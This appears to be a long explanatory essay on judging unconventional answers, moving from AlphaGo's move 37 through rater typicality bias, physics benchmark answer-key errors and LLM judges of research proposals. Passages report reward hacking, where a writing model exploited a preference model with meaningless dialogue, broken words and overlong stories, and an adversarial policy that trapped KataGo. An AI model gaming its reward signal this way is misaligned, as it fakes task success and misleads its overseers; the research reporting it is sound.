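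### A stone on the fifth line

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo had won the first of five games against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally against one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players call this a shoulder hit and normally make it one line closer to the edge. On the fifth line, it lets the opponent secure territory along the edge, which most teachers thought gave away too much.

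One commentator, a very strong player, called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its developers, was also puzzled, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with the others on the board. Google Arts & Culture quotes him as saying the move "goes against all conventional teaching."

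AlphaGo won about three hours later. In the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), Lee says he never felt he was leading. But a win is weak evidence that any single move was good. AlphaGo won the match four games to one, so it would probably have won the second game with an ordinary move too.

### How the search overruled imitation

DeepMind first trained a *policy network* to predict which move a strong human would play. The network gave move 37 a probability of about one in 10,000. About 325 points on the board were still empty, so this was roughly thirty times lower than the probability of picking that point at random. If AlphaGo had only imitated people, it would almost never have played there.

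A second part, the *value network*, estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on games between versions of the program, labeling each position with the eventual winner regardless of how respectable the moves looked.

AlphaGo combined the two in a search. It followed many possible continuations, judged the positions they led to with the value network and with quick simulated games, and averaged the results for each first move. To decide which move to examine next, it picked the one with the highest

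Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves humans would favor, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often.

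If all the moves seemed equally good, the search would first try a one-in-10,000 move after roughly 10,000 continuations. Whether it soon tries the move again depends on the result. Suppose c is 5 and the search has followed 40,000 continuations, 12,000 of them starting with a conventional move that has P = 0.3 and an average result of 0. The conventional move then scores 0.025. If the first try of the unusual move gives a result of 0.1, that move scores 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, and the search returns to it. After 100 tries with the same average, its bonus has almost disappeared, but it still scores 0.101. If the first result is −0.1 instead, the unusual move scores −0.05 and the search goes back to the conventional one. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

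Human habit therefore affected how soon a move was searched, but had little influence on the choice once the move had been searched thoroughly. The search results were still estimates, because the value network predicted how the game would end based on earlier games. Someone who could see those estimates had a reason to take move 37 seriously that the commentators lacked.

### What other programs and players made of it

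A better check came from KataGo, a later program that learned by playing against itself. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a computer analysis of the game, KataGo makes one other exchange of moves first and then plays move 37. This check is only partly independent. KataGo had not learned from AlphaGo's games, but both programs combine a search with networks trained on results, so they could share a weakness.

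Low probability alone would have been a poor reason to admire move 37, since most moves with such a low probability are bad. But AlphaGo had also given a one in 10,000 chance to Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, according to an AlphaGo researcher interviewed by the University of Toronto. The consensus was that this move turned the game, which AlphaGo lost.

After move 37, observers became more careful about calling AlphaGo's moves mistakes. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) describes an early move in the fifth game as one that looked like a mistake but could have been creative and effective. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan assured readers that the position of one stone in a game AlphaGo played against itself was not a misprint.

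Human players also learned from the programs. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) examined 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals, from before and after the first public release of a Go program stronger than any human. They measured a move's quality by how much it changed the player's chance of winning, and found that quality improved significantly after the release. A program calculated those chances, so a player who copied programs would score better almost automatically. This measure is tolerable in Go because the programs are still stronger than the people whose moves they evaluate. Lantz's *go lives* describes a match played ten years after Lee's, in which the Korean champion Shin Jinseo beat KataGo by two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap in his favor.

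### Raters and familiar text

Poems and advice can't be judged by a final result the way moves in Go can, so developers usually rely on a preference model trained on raters' choices. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that these choices favor familiar text, which they call *typicality bias*. In their example, an assistant asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time.

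*Verbalized Sampling* measures familiarity using *base models*, which are language models trained to predict text but not trained on preferences. A response is typical if a base model gives it a high probability. The raters' judgments come from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored each response separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of HelpSteer responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and tests whether the more typical response tended to score higher for helpfulness.

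Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. When the two responses differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the odds of this were 1.42 to 1 with one base model and 1.47 to 1 with another, so raters favored the more typical response about 59% of the time instead of 50%.

However, one response can be just as correct as another but clearer or better organized, and clear writing may well be more predictable, so some of the measured bias could be a preference for better answers. The researchers also found that base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs across four datasets. This is even weaker evidence, because they did not match those responses for correctness.

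### From a small bias to a large one

Preference training can make such a bias larger. Developers train the assistant to get a high reward, but they subtract a penalty when its output departs from the base model's. Let p(y) be the base model's probability for an answer y, and π(y) the trained model's. Training tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − b · log(π(y)/p(y))]

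Here r is the reward and b is the strength of the penalty. The probabilities π(y) have to add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't increase the sum, which means that r(y) − b · log(π(y)/p(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

π(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/b)

Now suppose that the reward is the answer's true quality q plus a bonus for familiarity, so that r(y) = q(y) + a · log p(y). The bonus becomes p(y) to the power a/b, and therefore

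π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + a/b) · exp(q(y)/b)

Two equally good answers keep the proportions they had in the base model if a is zero, but the more common answer gains if a is positive. For example, if their base probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and a/b is 1, the exponent is 2 and the proportions become 0.81 to 0.01, or 81 to 1. The more common answer ends at about 98.8% and the unusual one at 1.2%, even though no rater thought the unusual answer was worse in substance.

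An unusual answer can still win if it is good enough. To tie in this example, its quality must be higher by b times the natural logarithm of 81, or about 4.4b. That is twice the 2.2b it would need without the bias.

An exponent of 2 may be too high, though. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured the average per *token*, a word or piece of a word. They estimated a weight of 0.57 with one of the base models. For answers of 100 tokens, this makes a only 0.0057. With a penalty strength of 0.05, the exponent is then about 1.11, and the two answers end at 92% and 8%. For a joke of 20 tokens and a penalty strength of 0.02, the exponent is about 2.4, and the unusual joke almost vanishes. The measurements are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, and they suggest that it matters most for short answers.

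The training does not seem to erase the unusual answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked assistants for five responses with their probabilities, instead of just one response, the assistants' creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

### Familiar words and unfamiliar ideas

A bias toward probable wording need not be a bias against original ideas, since a writer can present a radical idea in ordinary sentences. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more creative text has higher *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable the words are to a language model. Unconventional solutions to practical problems had an average perplexity of 13.98, and conventional ones 14.11. Accepted machine-learning conference papers averaged 8.62, and rejected ones with similar scores for soundness and presentation averaged 8.50. These differences are tiny compared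 with the variation within each group. Perplexity is therefore a poor measure of originality, and the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues measured may do more to make an assistant's prose conventional than to suppress its ideas.

People sometimes prefer the unfamiliar. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) used a language model to score passages for novelty and found that the scores agreed with the preferences of both expert writers and ordinary readers. Readers of fiction presumably want more surprise than someone asking for help with a spreadsheet.

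The evidence that assistants give similar answers is stronger than the evidence that typicality bias is the cause. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while responses to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

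Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Using responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected, they found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. But nobody had measured how varied people's answers would be, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Jiang and colleagues did not try to establish a cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that a loss of variety isn't inevitable, because some models' output is more varied than the human text it is meant to match.

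### When raters disagree

*Artificial Hivemind* also tested automated evaluators, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not examine. For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 responses, giving 18,750 ratings. The study also collected 12,500 judgments comparing responses in pairs. Jiang and colleagues checked how well six reward models, four LLM judges and the probabilities from 56 language models tracked the average human score. All three kinds of evaluator tracked it less well when responses were similar in quality or when raters disagreed about them.

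Some of that drop is arithmetic. Suppose an evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the true scores also have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the true scores is about 0.71. Among responses whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the correlation falls to about 0.29, even though the evaluator is no less accurate. The average of 25 people's ratings is also a less certain target when they disagree strongly. The concern behind the test is still fair, because if people like two answers equally and the reward model scores one higher, training will push the assistant toward that answer for no good reason.

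*Beyond Correctness* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using pairs with a clear winner. Trained annotators scored stories, poems, advertisements and other writing for creativity, and the researchers kept 1,800 pairs in which at least two of three annotators agreed on the direction and the scores differed by at least one point out of three. They also removed responses with factual or grammatical faults and pairs with large differences in length. Reward models of the standard type, which can score 95% on a benchmark where answers differ in safety or accuracy, picked the more creative text only 52.7% of the time. LLM judges managed 53.9%. (Two of the four standard models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error, so the first average may be slightly off.)

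One reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, which is strong evidence that a preference model can learn to recognize creative writing. Two other models of the same kind scored between 50% and 63%, so the result does not show that reasoning is enough.

The standard reward models missed what the annotators mostly agreed on, so these failures can't be explained simply by reward models following the consensus too closely. *JudgeBreak*, a benchmark presented in 2026, reports that on creative writing rated by experts, reward models chose the better text only 11% to 15% of the time. Reversing every choice would have made them right at least 85% of the time, so their scores tracked something relevant to quality, but in the wrong direction. Simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity reached 96%, although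 they had the advantage of training on the experts' own labels. Where the annotators disagreed about quality, every method stayed near chance.

Another way to handle disagreement is to model each rater separately instead of averaging them. *PEBS* (2026) points out that some raters use the whole scale and others only part of it, so a model fitted to all of them together describes an average rater who matches no actual person. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues tested the individual approach on 307 product ideas that AI systems had generated from patents. They asked a language model to predict an expert's next score from examples of either that expert's past scores or several other experts' scores. The expert's own scores usually led to better predictions.

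Surprisingly, the experts themselves agreed somewhat on whether an idea was innovative, but not on whether it was technically sound. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement on innovativeness was 0.33 in language technology and 0.46 in materials chemistry. Their agreement on technical soundness was −0.03 and −0.28. A personalized judge can reproduce one expert's view of whether an idea is sound, but only building the product would show whether the expert was right.

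### What a final score leaves out

Training on results can also fail, because a value network learns from the positions in its training games and its estimates can be badly wrong elsewhere. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an opponent trained specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. The opponent plays poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90%. The opponent then catches KataGo in a trap that a human would easily see and avoid. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* lists unusual shapes and large fights as weaknesses of modern Go programs in general.

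A program trained on results can therefore misjudge the unfamiliar, as a reviewer can, but in Go the rest of the game exposes the mistake. To study a famous Go problem, KataGo's developer started some of the program's training games from positions that people had reached while trying to solve it. He did not tell the program which moves those people thought best, so their opinions affected only where those games started, and the program learned how good each position was from the results.

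Training on results also rewards only what the result measures. AlphaGo's training counted a win by half a point the same as a win by fifty, so when the program was ahead, it would give up points to make winning slightly more likely. Commentators could mistake such moves for errors, but the moves made sense for a program trained only to win. A developer who wanted large victories would have needed a different training signal.

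The same thing happens when developers treat a preference model's score as the result. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists the faults that appeared while a model trained on creative writing, in the order the researchers' method added penalties for them. By step 10, characters were exchanging dramatic lines that contradicted each other and meant nothing. By step 15, stories contained broken words and stray foreign characters, and by step 25 they ran well past 2,000 words, with extra scenes and epilogues. Typicality bias can't explain the broken words, because they are highly untypical. The preference model failed to mark them down, and training exploited that failure.

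Results that test a new scientific idea may be few and slow to arrive. AlphaGo's developers could average over millions of games, so it hardly mattered that a good move sometimes led to a loss. Geologists had only one history of the Earth to study, and they needed about fifty years to settle whether the continents had moved. Developers training a model to recognize such ideas could not wait that long for each example. Citations arrive sooner, but a model trained on them would again be learning from approval.

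## Physics benchmarks that marked correct answers wrong

The rules of Go determine who won each game. A physics benchmark's reference answers can be wrong, because they come from people or from programs that people wrote. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, a team led from Yale University, published an audit in which physicists re-examined AI models' answers that had been marked wrong on six widely used physics benchmarks. The physicists traced most of the supposed errors to the benchmarks or to the programs that graded the answers.

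Three of the benchmarks, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, draw mainly on existing exercises and exams. Specialists wrote original questions for the other three, which are HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (on the theory of solids and liquids) and CritPt. Faculty and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields and gave each apparent error one of three labels. A *model error* meant the model had answered a sound question wrongly. A *grader error* meant the grader had marked a correct answer wrong. A *benchmark error* meant the question or its reference answer was defective.

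The auditors attributed 194 of the 308 apparent errors to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. On the three sets from public sources, the benchmark or the grader was at fault in 148 of 152 apparent errors.

### One tension, written two ways

In a PHYBench question, three equal balls touch one another on a smooth surface, with a rope around them at the height of their centers. A fourth ball rests on top. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope. The top ball pushes each lower ball outward with a horizontal force of P/(3√2). The rope leaves each lower ball in two directions 60° apart, so it pulls the ball inward with a force of √3 T. These two forces balance, so T = P/(3√6).

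OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol gave that answer. The reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same thing, as multiplying top and bottom by √6 shows:

P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = √6P/18

PHYBench's grading program measures how much two written expressions differ, and it gave the model a score of zero. Substituting a number would have exposed the mistake, since both expressions give a tension of 2.45 newtons for a weight of 18 newtons.

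Grader errors accounted for 40 of the 56 cases on PHYBench and 48 of the 74 on PRISM-Physics. An auditor wrote of one PRISM-Physics answer that had scored zero, "The two responses are identical." No expert had disagreed with these answers, so a better grading program would fix the problem.

### Questions without a single answer

A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to travel from emission to detection, with 330, 66 and 33 nanoseconds as the choices, but gives no distance or speed. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the information was not enough to determine an answer, but the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

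Other questions omit a convention. One in CritPt asks for the energy of a model magnet but doesn't specify which of two common ways of writing the spins to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about metal fatigue that depends on a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, and a model that chooses it loses the point. The reference answer is also defensible, so the grading doesn't favor a false answer over a true one.

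### False reference answers

A false reference answer is a different problem, because a correct answer is then marked wrong for disagreeing with the approved one. In one HLE-Physics question, an observer sees four distant stars, with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at 90° to each other and star 3 at 135° to both. The question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θᵢⱼ is the angle the second observer sees between stars i and j.

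Motion changes the angles, but according to relativity it leaves this combination of them unchanged:

(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) / [(1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂)]

For the first observer all the angles are equal, so the combination is 1. It must also be 1 for the second observer, which gives

(1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) = (1 − cos 90°)/(1 − cos 135°) = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59

GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2. The reference answer was −√2, because the contributor set up the algebra correctly but made a mistake in the last step. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio cannot be negative. A reviewer could therefore have rejected −√2 without solving the problem.

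That was one person's slip, which the reviewers missed. A UGPhysics question is closer to a mistaken belief that many people share. Students learn that a particle on a spring returns to rest fastest under *critical damping*, the smallest resistance that prevents it from overshooting. The question asks whether a particle with less resistance could return to the equilibrium position sooner. The reference answer was no, but the model answered yes. If both particles start from rest, the critically damped one approaches the equilibrium position without reaching it, while the other soon passes through it. The auditor agreed with the model, but added that the question's author may have meant a return without overshooting, in which case the question was unclear.

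The audit's totals combine false reference answers with ill-posed questions. The best figure for false answers alone comes from Yeadon and colleagues, who closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 with a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They did not use model failures to choose the questions.

Benchmarks in other subjects have the same problem. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports a check by the research organization FutureHouse, whose figure includes misleading answers as well as incorrect ones. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), auditors of a tax benchmark found that the program generating its reference answers had left out a rule against negative amounts. Restoring the rule on one line of the tax form changed 27 of 300 answers.

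### Smaller sets and higher scores

Ansari and colleagues then rescored the models on corrected sets. The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's average over four attempts at each question, or five for the original CritPt score. The last two columns convert the percentages into numbers of questions.

| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
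| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 26.5 of 100 | 78.5 of 87 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 13.0 of 100 | 70.0 of 74 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 83.0 of 100 | 75.5 of 82 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 95.5 of 202 | 91.3 of 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30.5 of 50 | 42.8 of 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 22.6 of 70 | 47.3 of 54 |

The HLE-Physics score rose by 31 points, although the model gave slightly fewer correct answers than before. The whole increase came from removing 86 questions. For this benchmark and the three from public sources, the auditors examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run, and removed the defective ones. Removing questions that a model fails raises its score even if the model does no better on the rest.

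Removing them was still right, because a question with a false answer or no answer should not count against anyone. But the auditors did not check the questions the model had passed for defects. The model may have matched a false reference answer on some of those, and removing them too would lower the corrected score. The gains on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics are more convincing. There the model received credit for many more answers even though the set of questions was smaller, mainly because the new grader recognized equivalent expressions.

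The auditors reviewed every question in CMT-Benchmark, repaired 29 and removed one. In CritPt they covered 56 of the 70 questions and worked out their own reference answers, because the official ones are not public. With the original wording, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56. It would have scored 66% overall, twice the published score, even if it had failed the other 14. Since the wording was the same, most of the gap must come from the grading, the official answers or the conditions under which the model worked. Nobody can tell how much each contributed without seeing the official answers.

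### What the auditors saw before they decided

An auditor who reads a fluent solution before solving the problem may be persuaded by it. Wen and colleagues found that training a model to win people's approval could make them accept more of its wrong answers. On the four benchmarks where auditors reviewed only failures, the auditors were physics PhD students. They received the question, the reference answer, the model's response and a preliminary AI review. The protocol doesn't describe them solving the problem themselves first.

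Two students independently labeled 196 of these 250 cases. They disagreed on 56, and a third review settled each dispute. Only 22 of the disputes were about whether the model was at fault. The final count of model errors was 12, and counting all 22 disputes as well would raise it to at most 34 of the 250 cases, or 14%. However, both students had read the same AI review and could have shared its mistakes.

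The audits of CMT-Benchmark and CritPt followed a better procedure. The organizers asked each expert to outline an approach before reading any reference solution, although the experts could use AI tools. They found defects in 30 of 50 CMT-Benchmark questions and 21 of 56 CritPt questions. The auditors' judgment also matters less where anyone can check the result, as with the rope tension and the negative ratio.

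### Experts who corrected their own solutions

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems contributed by specialists. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, answered 49 correctly.

At first the organizers thought that Astra had made several more errors. They examined those answers and consulted the contributors, who found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. After the contributors corrected these mistakes, Astra's answer was right in every case.

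The organizers asked for numbers, which avoided disputes over equivalent formulas. After the runs, they found that two questions didn't specify a convention, and they accepted every choice the agents had made.

The contributors knew Astra's answer when they rechecked their work, as Yale's auditors had known GPT-5.6-Sol's. But the contributors had little reason to favor a machine's answer over their own, and they had to find a particular mistake before giving up their solution, so their verdicts are stronger evidence than the auditors' opinions. The method would miss any mistake that a contributor and the agents all made, because there would have been no disagreement to investigate.

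These problems required applying known techniques to new calculations, so Astra's answers did not challenge accepted physics. Astra and the contributors relied on the same theories, and the contributors could settle each disagreement by going through the steps. Geologists judging continental drift had no such procedure. The physics answers were much easier to judge, yet specialists at first counted correct ones as errors.

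### Better models, same answer key

A false reference answer denies credit to a model that solves the problem and gives full credit to one that repeats the mistake. This matters little while models are weak, because most of their failures are real. If 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are false and the models never match them, a model that solves every problem will score 95%.

| Sound questions the model solves | Score | Share of its "errors" that are due to false reference answers |
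|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

If 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a perfect model would score 95%, because its correct answers to those questions would be marked wrong. Such errors can also put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. A model that solves 96% of the sound questions and never matches a false answer scores 91.2%. A model that solves only 94% but matches three-fifths of the false answers, perhaps because it learned from the same sources as the people who wrote them, scores 92.3%. Ansari and colleagues warn that developers who train models to raise such scores may penalize correct reasoning.

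A more capable grader does not solve the problem if it is told to follow the reference answer. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five language models mark answers to school and university physics questions. On 652 answers that people had given full marks, the models' marks were off by roughly 4% to 12% of the marks available when they had a correct solution or none, and by 29% to 60% when they had a deliberately false one. The models could often identify a correct answer, but they followed the false solution. Their instructions encouraged this by telling them to compare each answer with the solution and be strict. The judge in *Humanity's Last Exam* has similar instructions.

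Benchmark organizers can instead treat a strong model's disagreement as a reason to check the reference answer. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors had to write out full solutions, which exposed several mistakes. They also revised some answers after seeing the models' replies and rechecked every question that no model had solved. This checking takes less work as models improve. With the figures in the last row of the table, a benchmark of 1,000 questions would leave about 60 to recheck, 50 of which would have a wrong reference answer.

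Someone still has to be able to decide who is right. A proof checker can verify a mathematical argument without a stored answer, but most scientific questions have no equivalent. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam with help from experts and AI models. They approved 668 unchanged and repaired 1,143, some of which had flaws only in the worked solution. They could not settle whether the other 689 were valid.

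## Language models as judges of research proposals

A research proposal has no answer to check until somebody does the research, whereas someone can work out the answer to a physics question even if the answer key is wrong. AI systems can now generate hundreds of research ideas, far more than anyone can try, so developers often ask a language model to choose among them.

Researchers have compared language models' judgments of research proposals with the opinions of experts who read the proposals or the resulting papers, and with the results when someone ran the experiments. Most models have agreed poorly with the experts, but a few have predicted the experimental results better than experts did.

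### Agreeing with safety researchers

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can choose between AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. A model's choice between two proposals is correct if it picks the one with the higher score.

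Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after talking. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

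Claude Fable 5, the best model when the benchmark was released in August 2026, matched the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even this result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models overweight how directly each one answers it. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers who set the labels had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model judged alone.

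### Approving weak proposals

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a narrower question, whether a planned experiment can test its hypothesis. The proposals come from papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. A language model extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan and left out the results. Ho and colleagues then used the conference reviewers' soundness scores for the papers to label 641 proposals as sound and 458 as weak.

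Twelve models approved an average of 74.0% of the weak proposals. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The table shows the averages with and without this instruction, and the likelihood ratios calculated from them.

| | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proposals approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
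| How much more often models approve sound proposals than weak ones | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| How much more often models reject weak proposals than sound ones | 3.2 times | 1.3 times |

With the standard prompt, a model's approval is very weak evidence that a proposal is sound. If half of all proposals are sound, one that a typical model approves has about a 55% chance of being sound. A rejection is more informative, because the models rarely reject anything. The strict prompt reverses this, making approvals more informative and rejections less so. But the gap between the approval rates for sound and weak proposals hardly changes, at 18 percentage points with one prompt and 16 with the other. On average, the strict prompt made the models harsher without making them better at telling sound proposals from weak ones.

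The strict prompt's effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 was the best judge with the standard prompt, approving 35% of weak proposals and 75% of sound ones, but with the strict prompt it rejected all 1,099. Claude Opus 4.6 improved with the strict prompt, approving 28% of weak proposals instead of 72% and still approving 66% of sound ones. A developer would therefore have to test a prompt on the model that will use it.

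The reviewers had read whole papers, so they may have marked some down because of results the models never saw. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers called unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so these labels are uncertain too, but hidden results probably don't explain most of the models' leniency. By late 2026, stronger models had replaced all twelve models tested, and they may be less lenient.

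These judges were mostly too lenient toward flawed proposals, so the common worry that AI judges will reject unconventional work is at best incomplete. But their leniency doesn't show that they are good at recognizing unconventional ideas. Ho and colleagues tested for flaws such as a poor comparison or a badly chosen metric, which an entirely conventional proposal can have.

### Verdicts on novelty

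Language models can also be too generous when they judge novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) used language models to reconstruct the research questions behind 746 recent computer science papers. Other models then wrote five questions from the same background literature. LLM judges rated the model-written questions as highly novel and preferred them to the papers' questions, especially when they saw both together. Human experts preferred the papers' questions far more often than the LLM judges did.

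The scoring favored the model-written questions, because the best of the five competed against a single question from the authors. A judge scoring at random, without ties, would prefer one of the five in five cases out of six. The disagreement with the experts is therefore more informative than the size of the judges' preference. The experts found many of the model-written questions too narrow, for instance because they stayed close to a single earlier paper. When the researchers asked LLM judges to score narrowness separately, the judges' scores matched the experts' opinions better. The judges could apparently detect narrowness, but they did not count it against novelty unless asked.

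The experts were not a neutral standard either. The authors' questions came from published papers among the most cited in their subfields, so other scientists had already approved of them.

Models tend to choose the middle of a numerical scale. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduced RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from ICLR papers, with novelty scores from 1 to 5 based on the reviewers' own. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) tested six leading models on it in *Think-Probe-Respond*. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and five of the six did not correctly identify any idea at either end of the scale. Their scores were off by an average of 0.8 to 1.0 points, while giving every idea in the test set a 3 would produce an average error of about 0.86.

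A judge that can't tell how novel an idea is can limit its error by answering 3, which is never off by more than two points. But such answers don't help a funder find the few most original ideas. The models' written reasons were better than their scores, and often mentioned the same overlaps with earlier work that human reviewers had noticed. Schopf and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' score from a model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning. It recognized more of the extreme cases, but was still wrong most of the time. Some of the improvement may come from learning how ICLR reviewers use the scale, but retraining the models themselves on the same scores helped less.

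### The same pair, a different prompt

The wording of the request can change a judge's verdict even when the ideas stay the same. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, paired highly rated ICLR papers that reviewers had praised as original with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in one attempt. One prompt told the judge that reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. Another prompt left out the reviewers and simply asked which idea was novel. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower with the second prompt, and its verdict differed on 55.8% of the pairs. (A tie counted as a wrong answer, so some of the drop may have come from a failure to choose.)

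Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the human idea was the more novel one in every pair. A computer science professor who didn't know which ideas came from the model checked 30 pairs and judged the human idea more novel in all of them. The strongest judge had got most of those pairs wrong. The instability doesn't depend on the assumption, because a judge that picks one idea with the first prompt and the other with the second must be wrong at least once.

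Developers often try to improve such judges by letting them look up related papers. This helped some of the judges in the study and made little difference to others. One judge correctly called an idea novel because it combined two concepts, but after reading papers that each presented one of the concepts, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients." This kind of false negative matters most here, because a judge that considers an idea unoriginal whenever its parts are familiar could reject even radical proposals.

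Conversely, a judge first correctly identified one of the model's ideas as a collection of known components, but labeled it novel after seeing related papers that did not include the same combination. Two systems built specifically to assess novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt and cost up to 32 times as much.

### Ideas these tests leave out

Benchmark organizers can grade a judge against expert opinion only when the experts agree, so each of these teams selected cases with a clear expert verdict.

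| Benchmark | Cases kept | Number |
|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Pairs with confident preferences and a score gap of at least 2 points | 92 pairs |
| SoundnessBench | Papers whose reviewers gave similar soundness scores, with an average of at most 2 or at least 3 | 1,099 of 35,209 papers, after further checks |
| RINoBench | Papers whose novelty scores differed by no more than 1 point | 3,535 of 6,410 papers, then 1,381 after further checks |
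| Sternlicht and colleagues | Papers near the top or bottom of their field, with no reviewer dissenting from the majority about novelty | Not comparable |

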